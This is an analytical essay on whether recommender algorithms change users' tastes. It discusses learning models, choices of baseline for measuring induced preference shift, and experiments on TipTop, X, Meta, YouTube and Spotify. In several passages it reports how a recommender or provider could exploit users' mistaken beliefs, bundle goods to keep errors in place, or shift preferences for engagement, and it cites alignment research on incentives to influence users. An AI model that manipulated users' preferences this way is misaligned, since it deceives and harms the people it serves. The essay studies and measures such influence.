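An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a listener values a jazz track at 2 and a bossa nova track at 8, but the service always plays one of each together. Ignoring the baseline and the noise, every pair gives the listener 10 units of enjoyment, which fits the true values but also fits 5 and 5, or 9 and 1. More pairs would only confirm the total, while playing the jazz track alone would reveal both values.

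Real listeners usually hear some tracks separately, and the main results of Della Lena and colleagues assume enough variety to rule out the extreme case. But a milder version of the problem remains. Suppose the listener hears each style alone once and then hears *m* pairs. If the noise has variance σ², the variances of the listener's estimates are:

- for the combined value of the two styles, 2σ²/(1 + 2*m*)
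- for the difference between their values, 2σ²

After ten pairs, the variance for the combined value has fallen from 2σ² to about 0.1σ². The variance for the difference has not fallen, so the listener is no closer to knowing which style they prefer. If the service had played ten single tracks instead, five of each style, the variance for the difference would have fallen to σ²/3, even though the listener would have heard half as much music.

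This is why popularity-biased exposure slows learning in the model. Della Lena and colleagues use the term for bundles that follow the dominant pattern in a consumer's past, giving most weight to goods the consumer has often encountered together. In the example, that bundle is the mixed pair. With each new pair, the listener learns more about what they already know best and nothing about what they know least. Della Lena and colleagues prove that this is the most effective way for a provider to slow a consumer's learning if it doesn't know the consumer's tastes or mistakes. Breaking up the usual combinations speeds learning up. They connect the result with the tendency of real recommenders to favour popular items, but the connection is loose, because popularity in the model refers to one person's history and not to what is popular among all users.

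A provider that does know the consumer's mistakes can keep them in place. If the listener believes that each style is worth 5, every mixed pair delivers the 10 they expected, so they have no reason to change their mind. The provider can also make a mistake worse. Suppose the listener has heard each style alone once and the two together once, and still believes, because of noise, that both are worth 5. The service now plays two jazz tracks and three bossa nova tracks. The listener expects 25 units of enjoyment and gets 28. The model's updating rule raises their estimate for bossa nova to about 5.7, which is an improvement, but it also raises their estimate for jazz to about 5.2, although its true value is 2.

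A platform could therefore mislead people about their tastes without changing those tastes. Asking users wouldn't expose this, because the listener would sincerely say they like jazz more than they used to, and their choices would agree with what they say.

Whether a provider would want to do this depends on what it sells. Della Lena and colleagues consider a monopolist that knows the consumer's true and estimated tastes and cares mostly about future profits. If selling an overrated good at its inflated value earns more than selling the best alternative at its true value, the monopolist protects the consumer's mistake. Otherwise, it helps the consumer discover the better good. A bundle alone therefore isn't evidence of bad intent.

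Based on the model, researchers could test for changed tastes by playing people single jazz tracks in January and again in June, asking them each time how much they expect to enjoy the track and then how much they did. If people are only learning their tastes, their expectations should change while their average enjoyment stays about the same. If their tastes have changed, their enjoyment should change too. The model can't be used to predict which happens in practice, because it assumes that tastes are fixed. It also assumes that people remember all their past experiences and weigh them as in a regression. Della Lena and colleagues present it as theory, without an experiment on real listeners.

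### Repetition and boredom

People can also come to like something more just because they have seen it repeatedly. In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc reported experiments in which people rated made-up words and unfamiliar characters more favourably the more often they had seen them. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect.

Discovery can raise or lower liking, since some people who try jazz find out that they dislike it. Repetition should raise liking on average, at least at first. This difference is useful but not decisive, because discovery will also raise average liking if people are too pessimistic about things they haven't tried. Researchers would learn more by randomly varying how many times people hear a track. People probably learn most of how they react to a track within a few plays, so a steady rise in liking after that would suggest that repetition is the cause.

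*Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* (Salvador, 2026) reports on a model that Samsun Knight, a marketing professor at the University of Toronto, published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics*. In the model, enjoyment of a style rises with exposure, peaks, and then falls as the style becomes too familiar. A recommender optimised for immediate engagement drops unfamiliar material before users have had time to develop a taste for it, and keeps serving a favourite after they have begun to tire of it. Because users can only choose from what they see, their choices seem to confirm its recommendations.

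In Knight's simulations, a moderate amount of prediction error sometimes left users better off by adding some variety to their feeds, but too much left them worse off. The model also implies that plays of jazz can stay high while the listener's enjoyment of it falls, so a log of plays can be misleading. The model is theoretical and uses no data on real subscribers. According to Salvador, Knight proposes comparing algorithmic playlists with human-curated ones and tracking how people respond to different amounts of exposure. If liking rose and then fell as exposure increased, the pattern would be hard to explain by information alone.

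### Habit or stable differences between people

Someone may also play jazz today because they played it yesterday. Economists call it state dependence when a past choice itself makes the same choice more likely later. State dependence is easy to confuse with stable differences between people. Economists trace this problem to work by James Heckman in 1981.

Suppose half of a service's listeners play jazz on 90% of days and the other half on 10% of days, and that what they play one day has no effect on the next. Of those who played jazz yesterday, 82% will play it today, compared with 18% of those who didn't. The gap exists because yesterday's jazz players are mostly jazz lovers, but it could be mistaken for strong evidence of habit.

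Following each person over time helps, but their tastes may also be drifting for other reasons, such as age. A random nudge works better. A service could put jazz at the top of some randomly chosen listeners' slates on Monday, then show everyone comparable slates on Tuesday. If the chosen listeners play more jazz than the others on Tuesday, Monday's nudge must have had a lasting effect. That effect could be habit, discovery or new information, so researchers would still need the other tests to tell which.

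Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, fitted a choice model to the viewing of about two million US Netflix users over 35 days in early 2025. In the model, a title's value to a viewer depends on how well it matches the viewer's current preferences, with a bonus if Netflix recommended it. Zielnicki and colleagues separate the bonus from the preferences by using the random variation that Netflix's recommender introduces to learn about viewers.

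They then checked the model against an experiment with eight groups of about a million users each, in which Netflix showed some categories of title more often and others less. The model's predictions of how viewing would shift between titles correlated at 0.86 with the actual shifts. A version in which recommendations only brought titles to mind did less well, which is consistent with the MovieLens finding that recommendations also inform people.

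Zielnicki and colleagues compared how likely people were to watch a title that Netflix recommended to them with how likely an average user was to watch it without a recommendation. About 51% of the difference arose because Netflix had recommended the title to people who already wanted it more. Another 42% arose because the recommendation had a larger effect on those people than on an average user, and only 7% came from the basic effect of recommending a title to anyone. Treating the whole difference as the recommender's influence would overstate that influence by about a factor of two.

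The model is less informative about why a viewer has particular preferences. It calculates current preferences from viewing history, so its estimate of someone's liking for sports shows may rise after they watch a film about sport. The film may have given them a new taste, or watching it may have revealed an existing taste that the model hadn't captured. Zielnicki and colleagues argue that random variation in recommendations also helps to identify the effect of past viewing on later choices, but they say they are more interested in modelling how preferences evolve than in separating habit from stable differences. A change in this kind of model's estimate is therefore weak evidence that a viewer's taste has changed.

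The predictions below assume that researchers vary the recommendations at random and show everyone comparable slates after the recommendations stop. Without comparable slates, a recommender that has learned from the extra plays could sustain them by itself, as in the sleep-reminder experiment.

| Mechanism | Novices | Experienced users | After the recommendations stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| News about items | Choices change most, in either direction | Little effect, apart from reminders and unfamiliar items | Choices stay changed for as long as people remember what they learned |
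| Discovery of one's own taste | Expectations move up or down after a trial | Little effect, unless they have always met the goods together | Choices stay changed, and enjoyment of a given item stays about the same |
| Repetition | Liking rises over the first exposures | Liking levels off and then falls | Fondness may last, and boredom may lift after a break |
| Habit | Little effect at first, growing with each choice | A strong pull towards the usual choice | Choices drift back gradually as other habits form |

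## Choosing what to compare the user's tastes with

Suppose tests like these show that the jazz listener's liking for jazz really did rise, from 10 in January to 40 in July. How much of this rise the recommender induced depends on the baseline a researcher chooses for comparison, such as a random feed, last year's algorithm or no recommender at all.

### A definition of influence

A precise definition comes from Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They write θ for a person's state of mind, meaning everything that affects how the person values things. Over *H* time steps the person passes through a trajectory of states, θ₀ to θ_{H−1}. Chance plays a part in what people see and choose, so a policy π produces a probability distribution over trajectories. The definition also assumes an inactive policy, π_noop, which always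 does nothing. A policy influences the person if

*P*(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ *P*(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop)

The right-hand side describes the person's natural shift. An objective such as maximising clicks creates an incentive to influence people if every policy that is best for that objective influences them in this sense. Whether a recommender has such an incentive therefore also depends on what we compare the person's tastes with.

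Comparing whole distributions can reveal effects that averages hide. Suppose a listener's liking for jazz would stay at 20 under the inactive policy. Under the recommender, it moves to either 40 or 0 with equal probability, depending on chance in the first few slates. The expected value is 20 in both cases, so a measure based on expected preferences, like the one in *Constructive Alignment*, would show no influence, but the definition above would. That definition also distinguishes a feed that raises the liking to 40 within a week from one that does so over six months.

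Researchers who want to test for changed tastes need to adapt the definition in two ways. First, they should compare only the part of the state θ that represents preferences. θ also includes beliefs and emotions, so telling a listener that a record exists would otherwise count as influence. Second, they should measure the size of the difference, not just whether there is one. The definition counts any difference, however small, and Carroll and colleagues accepted in 2022 that every recommender has some influence on preferences.

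Their 2022 paper proposes one way to measure it:

*D* = Σ E[*x_t*·*u_t* − *x_t*·*b_t*]

*x_t*·*u_t* is the value, at time *t*, of the item the user chooses under the recommender, and *b_t* represents the preferences they would have had under the baseline. If the listener picks a jazz track that is worth 8 to them now but would have been worth 5 with their baseline tastes, that choice adds 3 to *D*. Designers can train a recommender to keep *D* small. However, *D* only covers items that the user chooses. If the listener has lost their taste for opera and the feed never offers any, that change doesn't affect *D*.

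### Four answers for one listener

Suppose we somehow knew where the listener would have ended up under each of four baselines. The figures are invented.

| Baseline | Liking for jazz in July under the baseline | Induced shift | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The listener's first tastes | 10 | 30 | The whole change since January |
| The trend among people of the same age | 15 | 25 | Change beyond what is usual at that age |
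| A random feed | 25 | 15 | The effect of choosing items for this listener |
| The previous algorithm | 35 | 5 | The effect of the latest update |

A company could truthfully report a shift of 5 points in a user's tastes and a critic a shift of 30, because they used different baselines. Researchers who study whether feeds amplify certain posts face the same problem. Tech Policy Press' *Making Amplification Measurable* argues that they should state exactly which alternative algorithm they use as the baseline, because no baseline is universally correct or neutral. Ideally, they would also choose it before seeing the results.

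The induced shift can be larger than the total change in a user's tastes. If a random feed would have lowered the listener's liking for jazz to 5, the induced shift would be 35 points, although the listener moved only 30. In the simulations by Carroll and colleagues, users with a random feed drifted in the opposite direction to the trained recommenders' push, so a comparison with users' first tastes would have understated the recommenders' effect.

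Netflix data show how much the choice of comparison can matter, though for engagement rather than taste. Zielnicki and colleagues used their choice model to predict how much engagement would fall if Netflix replaced its recommender. The predicted fall was 16% with random recommendations, 12% with recommendations based on popularity alone, and 4% with matrix factorisation, the kind of algorithm Netflix used about ten years earlier. The current recommender's estimated effect is therefore four times as large when compared with random recommendations as when compared with matrix factorisation.

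### First tastes

Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, built a benchmark called Mirror that judges recommendation algorithms by users' first tastes. The users are simulated, which makes it possible to ask them about everything in the catalogue:

1. Before any recommendations, each user sees every item alone, so that neighbouring items can't affect the response. The probability that the user clicks on the item is its initial score, and the items with the highest scores are the user's favourites.
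2. The algorithm trains on data from these users and then recommends items to them.
3. Zhu and colleagues calculate the click rate, *C*, and the share of clicks that go to the original favourites, *F*.

They combine the two into a Manipulation Score:

exp( max{(*F*₀ − *F*)/(*F*₀ + *F*), 0} + max{(*C* − *C*₀)/(*C* + *C*₀), 0} )

*F*₀ and *C*₀ are the values for a reference ordering, which ranks the same items by how likely the user is to click on them, most likely first. A score of 1 means no sign of manipulation, and the score rises when an algorithm gets more clicks but a smaller share of them goes to favourites.

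One of their experiments shows the kind of trick the benchmark can catch. A simulated traveller, whose tastes stay the same throughout, chooses among three ways to travel. The favourite is fast and expensive, the second is slow and cheap, and the third is a decoy that resembles the second but is both slower and more expensive. Moving the favourite from the top of the list to the bottom raised the click rate from 25.6% to 26.4% and cut the favourite's share of clicks from 50% to 24%. Most of the fall in that share seems to come from the favourite's lower position, since the same move cut the share from 45% to 21% when an ordinary third option replaced the decoy. But the click rate then stayed at 26.6%, so moving the favourite down increased clicks only when the decoy was present.

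The Manipulation Score can penalise an algorithm for helping people find something new that they like. Suppose the reference ordering of some albums would get 40 plays for every 100 albums shown, 20 of them for old favourites. Another ordering puts some unfamiliar jazz near the top, and the listener tries it and enjoys it. Total plays rise to 60, and plays of old favourites rise to 24. But the favourites' share falls from 50% to 40%, so the Manipulation Score is about 1.36, the same as if a decoy had fooled the listener into the extra plays. The initial scores permanently fix the list of favourites, so by definition anything the listener comes to like later counts against the algorithm.

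Mirror has a second measure, Preference Shift, for changes over many rounds of recommendations. It compares the user's original ranking of favourites, *L*₀, with the ranking in round *r*, *L_r*:

Preference Shift = 1 − (1 − *p*) Σ *p*^(*d*−1) · (overlap of the top *d* items in *L*₀ and *L_r*)/*d*

The sum runs over depths *d* = 1, 2, 3, …, and *p* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the lower places matter. If two long rankings differ only in the order of their top two items, the shift is 1 − *p*, so the same swap scores 0.1 if the researcher sets *p* at 0.9 and 0.5 if they set it at 0.5. Results for different values of *p* aren't comparable, and a researcher can't tell from any of them whether the user discovered the new favourite or the algorithm wore them down. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) criticises work that equates manipulation with "any significant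 change in preference", because this confuses manipulation with influence in general.

Zhu and colleagues report that algorithms that got more clicks also manipulated users more. This is partly true by construction, since extra clicks raise the Manipulation Score. They separately found that the favourites' share fell and that algorithms using people's recent history shifted their preferences further. Both findings concern simulated users.

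A user's first tastes are a reasonable baseline over a short period, such as a single slate or sitting, because people have little time to mature or discover anything. They are also reasonable when a user has asked for help in sticking to them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues give the example of Alice, who tells an AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to help her order some. Her first preference is a plausible standard because she asked to be bound by it, though whether it should still bind her is disputable. Over months or years, a researcher who uses first tastes will attribute every kind of change to the recommender. Carroll and colleagues call this baseline "very crude" and don't want a system that tries to keep people's preferences static.

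### A random feed

To find a better baseline, Carroll and colleagues asked what it would mean for preferences to change naturally. Their ideal is an "omniscient" user who can access and process all content, whatever the slate shows, and who fully controls how their own preferences develop. Since no such users exist to provide data, Carroll and colleagues use random slates as a stand-in. Random slates are at least not chosen to serve a goal, and they don't depend on what the user does.

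A user with a random feed discovers titles only by chance, and so knows far less than the ideal, omniscient user, who has nothing left to discover. Netflix has about 7,000 titles in the United States. If a service of that size showed ten random titles at a time, a given title would have a 1 in 700 chance of appearing on each slate. After 100 slates, the user would have seen only about 13% of the catalogue.

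A random feed is also an unusual influence. If a quarter of the tracks in a catalogue are jazz, about a quarter of the feed will be too, which is far more jazz than most people hear in daily life. The listener might come to like it through repetition alone. In the example, a random feed would have raised the listener's liking for jazz from 10 to 25. Subtracting those 15 points treats them as natural, but they could result from the company's decision to license so much jazz. A company could even make its recommender look less manipulative by buying another jazz label, because this would raise the baseline.

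Researchers also have to decide how much of the service to randomise. In the Netflix predictions, viewers could still search for titles, and the row for resuming unfinished ones was unchanged, so viewers with random recommendations could keep watching what they already liked. If only random titles were available, viewers would have to try new things or leave, and might end up with quite different tastes.

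Still, a random feed is the right choice for testing Russell's claim. It has the same catalogue and app but doesn't select items for the user, so comparing it with the recommender isolates the effect of selection. It is also easy to switch on for a randomly chosen group of users. However, the 15 points in the example would include any honest help the recommender gave. A recommender that quickly found jazz for someone who was always going to love it would also shift their tastes more in six months than a random feed would.

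### No recommender, or a chronological feed

The definition by Carroll, Foote and colleagues uses an inactive policy, but it is unclear what an inactive recommender would do. It might show a blank page with a search box. The listener would then probably search for names they already knew, and their old tastes would tend to persist. Or there might be no app at all, and the listener might turn on the radio, where someone else chooses the music. Carroll, Foote and colleagues admit that the inactive policy is hard to define in practice, and suggest extra caution about influence where defining the policy is especially hard.

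The inactive-policy baseline suits someone deciding whether a person should use the recommender at all, such as a parent or a school. They need to know what the person would do instead, including outside the app, and comparing two feeds within the app can't show that. A difference from this baseline isn't by itself a reason for complaint. People use some systems because they want to change, and Carroll, Foote and colleagues mention educational assistants and therapy chatbots.

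Some critics would prefer a feed that shows the newest posts first. Twitter used such a feed as the baseline in a study of posts by elected officials in seven countries from April to August 2020, but the study measured how far the posts spread, not their effect on readers' preferences. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Will Amplification Mean in Court*, a chronological baseline makes most sense on platforms such as Twitter, which have one main feed and where the accounts a user follows supply a clear set of relevant posts. It makes less sense on Facebook, and it would be an odd choice for a music service, since few people want to hear songs in order of release.

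Where users do follow accounts, past recommendations may have shaped their follow lists. Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* points out that common baselines depend on parts of the system's current state, which past amplification and bias helped to produce. Suppose the listener follows twenty jazz musicians because the recommender suggested them in the spring. If the researcher switches the listener to a chronological feed in July, it will be full of jazz, and the recommender's effect will look small. Using the January follow list would avoid this, but it would leave out any musicians the listener would have found unaided since then. A chronological feed is the right baseline for deciding whether a platform should offer users that option, since it is the feed they would get.

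### The previous algorithm

Platforms can easily compare a new recommender with the one it replaces, because they already have both. This is the right comparison for engineers deciding whether to release an update, or for anyone who wants to know whether a particular update caused a problem. In the example, the induced shift measured this way is only 5 points.

Small differences can add up, though. Suppose a company replaces its algorithm six times, and each replacement raises the listener's liking for jazz by 5 points more than its predecessor would have. Every update passes a test that allows shifts of up to 5 points, but the sixth replacement raises the listener's liking by 30 points more than the original algorithm would have. Comparing each new version with the same old one would reveal this, provided the old version didn't learn from data the newer ones produced. If it did, it would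 inherit some of their effects, which is the Knight First Amendment Institute's objection again.

A small difference also doesn't rule out manipulation by the older algorithm. If the listener would have ended up at 25 with the random feed and at 35 with the older algorithm, the older algorithm was already adding 10 points.

### People of the same age

Growing older is the most familiar innocent explanation for a change in taste, and jazz is a good test of it. *Age trends in musical preferences in adulthood 1* (2017) covers 4,002 adults aged 18 to 65. About half rated genre names and the rest rated short clips. In both groups, liking for "jazzy" music (which also included blues, funk, Latin and reggae) rose with age and peaked at the end of middle adulthood.

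This doesn't show that the listener would have drifted towards jazz. Each person answered only once, in 2012 or 2013, so the older people may have liked jazz since their youth. French surveys from four decades make this a serious possibility. According to CultureCase's summary of them, *Music tastes each generation are shaped what genres are popular during youth* (2025), people are especially attached to the music that was around when they were young. If that explains the pattern, today's young adults may never like jazz as much as their parents do.

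Fashions also change for everyone at once. Ma (2021), in *What are the temporal dynamics of taste?*, analysed surveys from 1982, 1992, 2002 and 2012 that asked about 21,000 Americans whether they liked each of ten genres. Ma estimates that people in their fifties liked about 0.66 more genres than people in their twenties. But the estimated effect of the survey year fell by about 0.74 genres between 1992 and 2002, so one decade made more difference than thirty years of age. Separating the effects of age, date and generation requires an assumption, because a person's age is the date minus their year of birth. Ma assumes that a generation's distinctive tastes come from historical changes affecting people differently at different ages.

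Following people's listening over many years is more informative. *Soundtracks of Our Lives* (Golubovikj, Ferwerda and colleagues, 2025) does this with records from the music site Last.fm, taken from a published collection covering February 2005 to March 2020 (Schedl, Brandl and colleagues, 2022). According to the University of Gothenburg's *We get less favourite songs as we age*, the study covered more than 40,000 users and 542 million plays. Listening became broader between adolescence and adulthood, then narrower and more personal, and older listeners often returned to the music of their youth. Ma's respondents, by contrast, liked more genres until their fifties. Both findings could be true, since people may like more kinds of music and still play fewer of them.

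The Last.fm data are the closest thing here to a real age baseline, but they include music that recommenders chose, because Last.fm collects plays from services such as Spotify. If recommenders had pushed everyone towards jazz, the trend for each age group would have risen too. Subtracting that trend from the listener's change would then remove the effect the researcher was looking for.

The length of the period also matters, because most of these age differences emerge over decades. A rise of 5 points in six months therefore probably overstates the effect of maturation. *From death metal to R&B?* (2010) followed 236 young Dutch people for 21 months and found that their favourite artists changed often, but their preferences for broad styles such as rock and dance stayed highly consistent, more so among older participants. A large change in the listener's liking for jazz as a whole would therefore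 need an explanation, even though a change in their favourite musicians would be ordinary.

A listener's tastes may differ from other people's for reasons that don't involve a recommender. *Environmental Changes and the Dynamics of Musical Identity* (2019) studied the streaming habits of people who had moved between US states. Their tastes were generally robust but reflected past and present surroundings, and the place where they spent their adolescence seemed especially important. A comparison group should therefore match the listener on where they live and grew up, as well as on age.

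An age trend is most useful when the records span years and there is no control group. It can help researchers decide which shifts to investigate by showing that a listener has changed more than their peers, but it can't show that the recommender caused the change. If researchers can instead randomly assign similar people to two feeds, both groups age by the same amount on average. Subtracting one group's change from the other's then largely cancels out the effect of maturation, so researchers don't need to estimate it.

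## Measuring the shift with randomised experiments

The largest experiments that assign people to different feeds have been about politics or hateful posts, not music or film. They still show how researchers can measure an induced shift and what can hide it. In a few smaller experiments, researchers have tried to lead listeners to a new genre, which is closer to the jazz example.

### Random posts on an Indian video platform

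In February 2023, an Indian video platform with about 200 million users replaced the personalised feeds of 2 million randomly chosen users with random ones. Another 6 million kept their usual feeds as a control group. The change lasted until the end of the year, and the users did not know about it. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) gives the platform the pseudonym TipTop and describes it as similar to TikTok. Kalra's results cover the first month and 231,814 active Hindi-language users, about 63,000 of whom had the random feed.

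Kalra focuses on "toxic" posts, meaning those that a Google tool scores as likely to drive people out of a discussion, and particularly on posts that attack India's Muslim minority. Over the month:

- The control group spent almost 7 hours on the app, and users with random posts spent 35% less.
- The control group saw an average of 19 toxic posts, and users with random posts saw 27% fewer.
- Users with random posts shared 20% fewer toxic posts.
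- Their chance of sharing a toxic post once they had seen it was 18% higher.

Dividing the averages gives a smaller rise in that last figure, about 10% (0.80/0.73 = 1.10). The difference may come from averaging each user's own ratio instead of dividing one average by another.

Users shared a larger fraction of the toxic posts they still saw, which suggests that their tastes are stable. If they had wanted toxic posts only because the algorithm kept serving them, a month with fewer should have weakened that appetite and lowered the fraction they shared. The fraction rose most among the fifth of users whose feeds had previously been the most toxic. They saw 49% fewer toxic posts but shared only 34% fewer.

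Random posts increased exposure to toxic content for the fifth of users whose feeds were the least toxic. These users saw about 13 toxic posts in the month, compared with 10 for similar users in the control group. They did not share more toxic posts, but three extra posts in a month is a very small increase in exposure.

Kalra also surveyed more than 8,000 users and found no difference in political attitudes between the two groups. The survey was precise enough to rule out changes of 5 percentage points or more.

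The experiment doesn't rule out that the algorithm had shaped some users' tastes, mainly because the participants had already seen its personalised posts before the experiment began. Kalra included only people who had viewed at least 200 posts in December 2022, and the average account dated from that year. If months of personalised posts had given someone a taste for hateful jokes, a month of random ones might not remove it. The experiment therefore tests whether such a taste fades quickly, not how it arose.

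Some users also left the app or used it less. Those with the most toxic feeds viewed 23% fewer posts, and in the survey they reported spending more time on other platforms, where they may have found similar material. Kalra recalculated the results under extreme assumptions about who had left (Lee bounds), and they barely changed. This addresses the missing data on users who quit, but not what people watched elsewhere. The survey was meant to reach beyond the app, but the response rate was low on WhatsApp and only about 40% by telephone. It also asked about politics and other social groups, but not about how much people enjoyed toxic posts.

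TipTop's algorithm represents each user's tastes as a list of numbers and finds posts to match. To create the random feed, the platform replaced each treated user's list with a random one from a region around the average user's list. Treated users therefore saw something like an average user's feed, not an even sample of the catalogue. If the algorithm had pushed everyone's tastes in the same direction, the average feed would reflect that push, and the comparison would not detect it.

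Kalra's model can't settle the matter either, because it assumes that preferences are fixed. It predicts the toxic proportion of a user's shares, *s*, from the toxic proportion of their feed, *q*, and their own taste for toxic posts, *p*:

*s* = *q*^θ · *p*^(1−θ)

Kalra estimates θ at 0.16, so halving the toxic proportion of the feed would cut the toxic proportion of shares by only about 10%. In the model, the feed affects sharing because users learn from it what their social group finds acceptable, while *p* stays fixed. Kalra measures *p* from what users shared before the experiment. If the algorithm had already increased someone's taste for toxic posts by then, the model would count that increase as part of the person's own taste.

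The higher sharing rate also has a more ordinary explanation. Someone who forwards one rude joke every day shares a fifth of them if the feed offers five a day and a third if it offers three. Their habit is stable, but the rate doesn't show whether they enjoy the jokes more, less or the same.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of X could choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed, which reordered these posts and added others. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid US users to keep to one of the two feeds, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 76% had used the algorithmic feed before the study and 24% the chronological one. The study therefore contains two experiments, one on switching the algorithm on and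 one on switching it off.

| Feed before, then during the experiment | Prioritise issues Republicans consider important | Consider the investigations into Trump unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological, then chronological | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological, then algorithmic | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Algorithmic, then algorithmic | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
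| Algorithmic, then chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

Random assignment makes the first two rows comparable. Switching the algorithm on raised the three figures by 4.7, 5.5 and 7.4 percentage points. These estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the first is 0.7 to 8.7 points. The last two rows, also comparable because of random assignment, differ by about one point or less.

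The second and third rows also show that people who had used the algorithm for seven weeks gave much the same answers as people who had used it all along. This is consistent with the algorithm having an early, lasting effect. However, people chose their original feeds, so this comparison isn't randomised. Those who began with the chronological feed were somewhat older, better educated and more likely to use X for news.

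The effects of switching the algorithm on and off clearly differ, though a significant result in one group and not the other wouldn't show this by itself. Switching it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index that combines all the questions about policy and current events. If switching it off undid this, the estimate should be about −0.12. It was +0.02, and its *p*-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.06.

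Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry mainly by the accounts people follow. They collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed, political activists' posts were 27% more likely, and news organisations' posts were 58% less likely. They also checked which accounts 2,387 participants followed after the experiment. Among people who had started with the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't switch. Switching the algorithm off made no difference among people who had started with it.

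The accounts people follow while using an algorithmic feed still affect what they see after they turn the algorithm off. Gauthier and colleagues estimated what each person's chronological feed would contain at the end of the experiment. It would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts for people who had switched the algorithm on than for people who had stayed with the chronological feed. Returning to the chronological feed would therefore not have restored what the first group used to see.

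This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The evidence that its effects last comes from different people, who had used it before the study began. They may differ from the chronological users in ways the surveys didn't measure, such as how much they want to control what they see. The algorithmic feed was also X's default, so the chronological users had chosen to avoid it, and some had probably used it first. The experiment may therefore understate what the algorithm does to someone who has never seen it.

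Neither switch affected which party people identified with, or the gap between their feelings towards the two parties. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that such loyalties are too rigid to change in a few weeks. Opinions about a current investigation are easier to change, and new information alone may change them. Someone who reads many posts about crime may rank it higher among the country's problems without any change in what they care about. Following a new activist may likewise mean only that the user has discovered an account that suits them, and the effects seem to have come mostly from Republicans and independents. The experiment is good evidence that X's algorithm changed what people said and whom they followed, but weaker evidence that it changed their underlying preferences.

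Kalra's survey could rule out shifts of 5 points, but the shift in policy priorities on X was 4.7 points, so an effect of that size could have gone unnoticed on TipTop.

### What switching an algorithm off can miss

In the earlier example, the listener's liking for jazz reached 40 with the recommender and would have reached 25 with a random feed. If a researcher takes many listeners who have already been affected this way and gives half of them a random feed for a month, everyone may still be at 40. The estimated effect of switching the recommender off would then be zero, the same as if the recommender had never affected anyone. The researcher can tell these two cases apart only by studying people who were not already exposed to the recommender.

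This matters for a well-known experiment from the 2020 US election, in which academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. According to Gauthier and colleagues, the change substantially altered the political content these users saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their polarisation or political attitudes. X users whose algorithmic feed was switched off showed the same pattern, so we can't conclude from the Meta result that the algorithms had no political effect in the years before the experiment. Kalra raises another problem, which is that participants had to opt in.

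A targeted change to a feed can measurably affect people despite their past exposure, even though replacing the whole algorithm on Meta's platforms had no measurable effect. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 people on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The researchers used a language model to find posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, then moved them up or down in participants' feeds without X's cooperation. This shifted participants' feelings towards the other party by two points on a 100-point scale. The effect is small, and hostility may change faster than tastes do.

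Experiments on YouTube have controlled exactly what people see, but for much shorter periods. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, arranging recommendations to create "filter bubbles" and "rabbit holes", and found limited effects on political views. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, participants used a custom-built interface and watched for an average of 23 minutes before answering the survey. This is evidence against the idea that one evening of slanted recommendations radicalises people, but the experiments were too short to tell us much about tastes that take months to form.

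Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) experimented with automated accounts, which they call "counterfactual bots", instead of people. Each bot first builds up a real user's viewing history. Some bots then keep replaying what the user watched, while others follow YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. Comparing the two helps to separate what the recommender would lead someone to watch from what the person chose. Gauthier and colleagues count this work among several studies that found little evidence of filter bubbles on YouTube and Google. But bots have no tastes that could change. If a recommender slowly made someone keener on partisan videos, the bot replaying that person's history would watch those videos too, and the shift would look like the person's own choice. Bots can therefore be used to test whether a recommender leads towards some kind of content, but not whether people who follow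 its recommendations come to like that content.

### Leading listeners to a new genre

Experiments on music measure tastes, unlike those on political attitudes, but they are much smaller. They also differ from typical recommender use because participants know about the new genre and have usually agreed to explore it. The MovieLens experiment described earlier doesn't provide this evidence for film, because it measured what people watched and what they expected of films, not whether their tastes changed.

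Liang and Willemsen (2022), in *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration behavior*, asked Spotify users to pick an unfamiliar genre and explore it over six weeks. They listed the genres furthest from each user's current taste first. They randomly assigned each participant a first playlist of either mostly typical tracks from the genre or mostly tracks close to what the participant already liked. From the second session, participants could adjust this balance with a slider. Of the 338 people in the analysis, 251 completed all four sessions.

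The nudge affected where people set the slider a week later, but this effect then faded. However, Liang and Willemsen found that participants' most-played Spotify tracks were closer to the chosen genre in energy, mood, danceability and acoustic sound at the end than at the start. The average distance fell by 0.034, a small change given that initial distances ranged from near 0 to about 1. It fell further for people who had started with the more typical playlist.

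This need not mean that anyone's taste changed. Liang and Willemsen had asked participants to listen to the playlists, and those plays could enter the list of most-played tracks. Daily Spotify users shifted less, as one would expect if the playlists made up a smaller part of their listening. Every participant had the tool, so there was no control group, and the researchers acknowledge that outside factors could explain the change. They also took no measurements after removing the tool.

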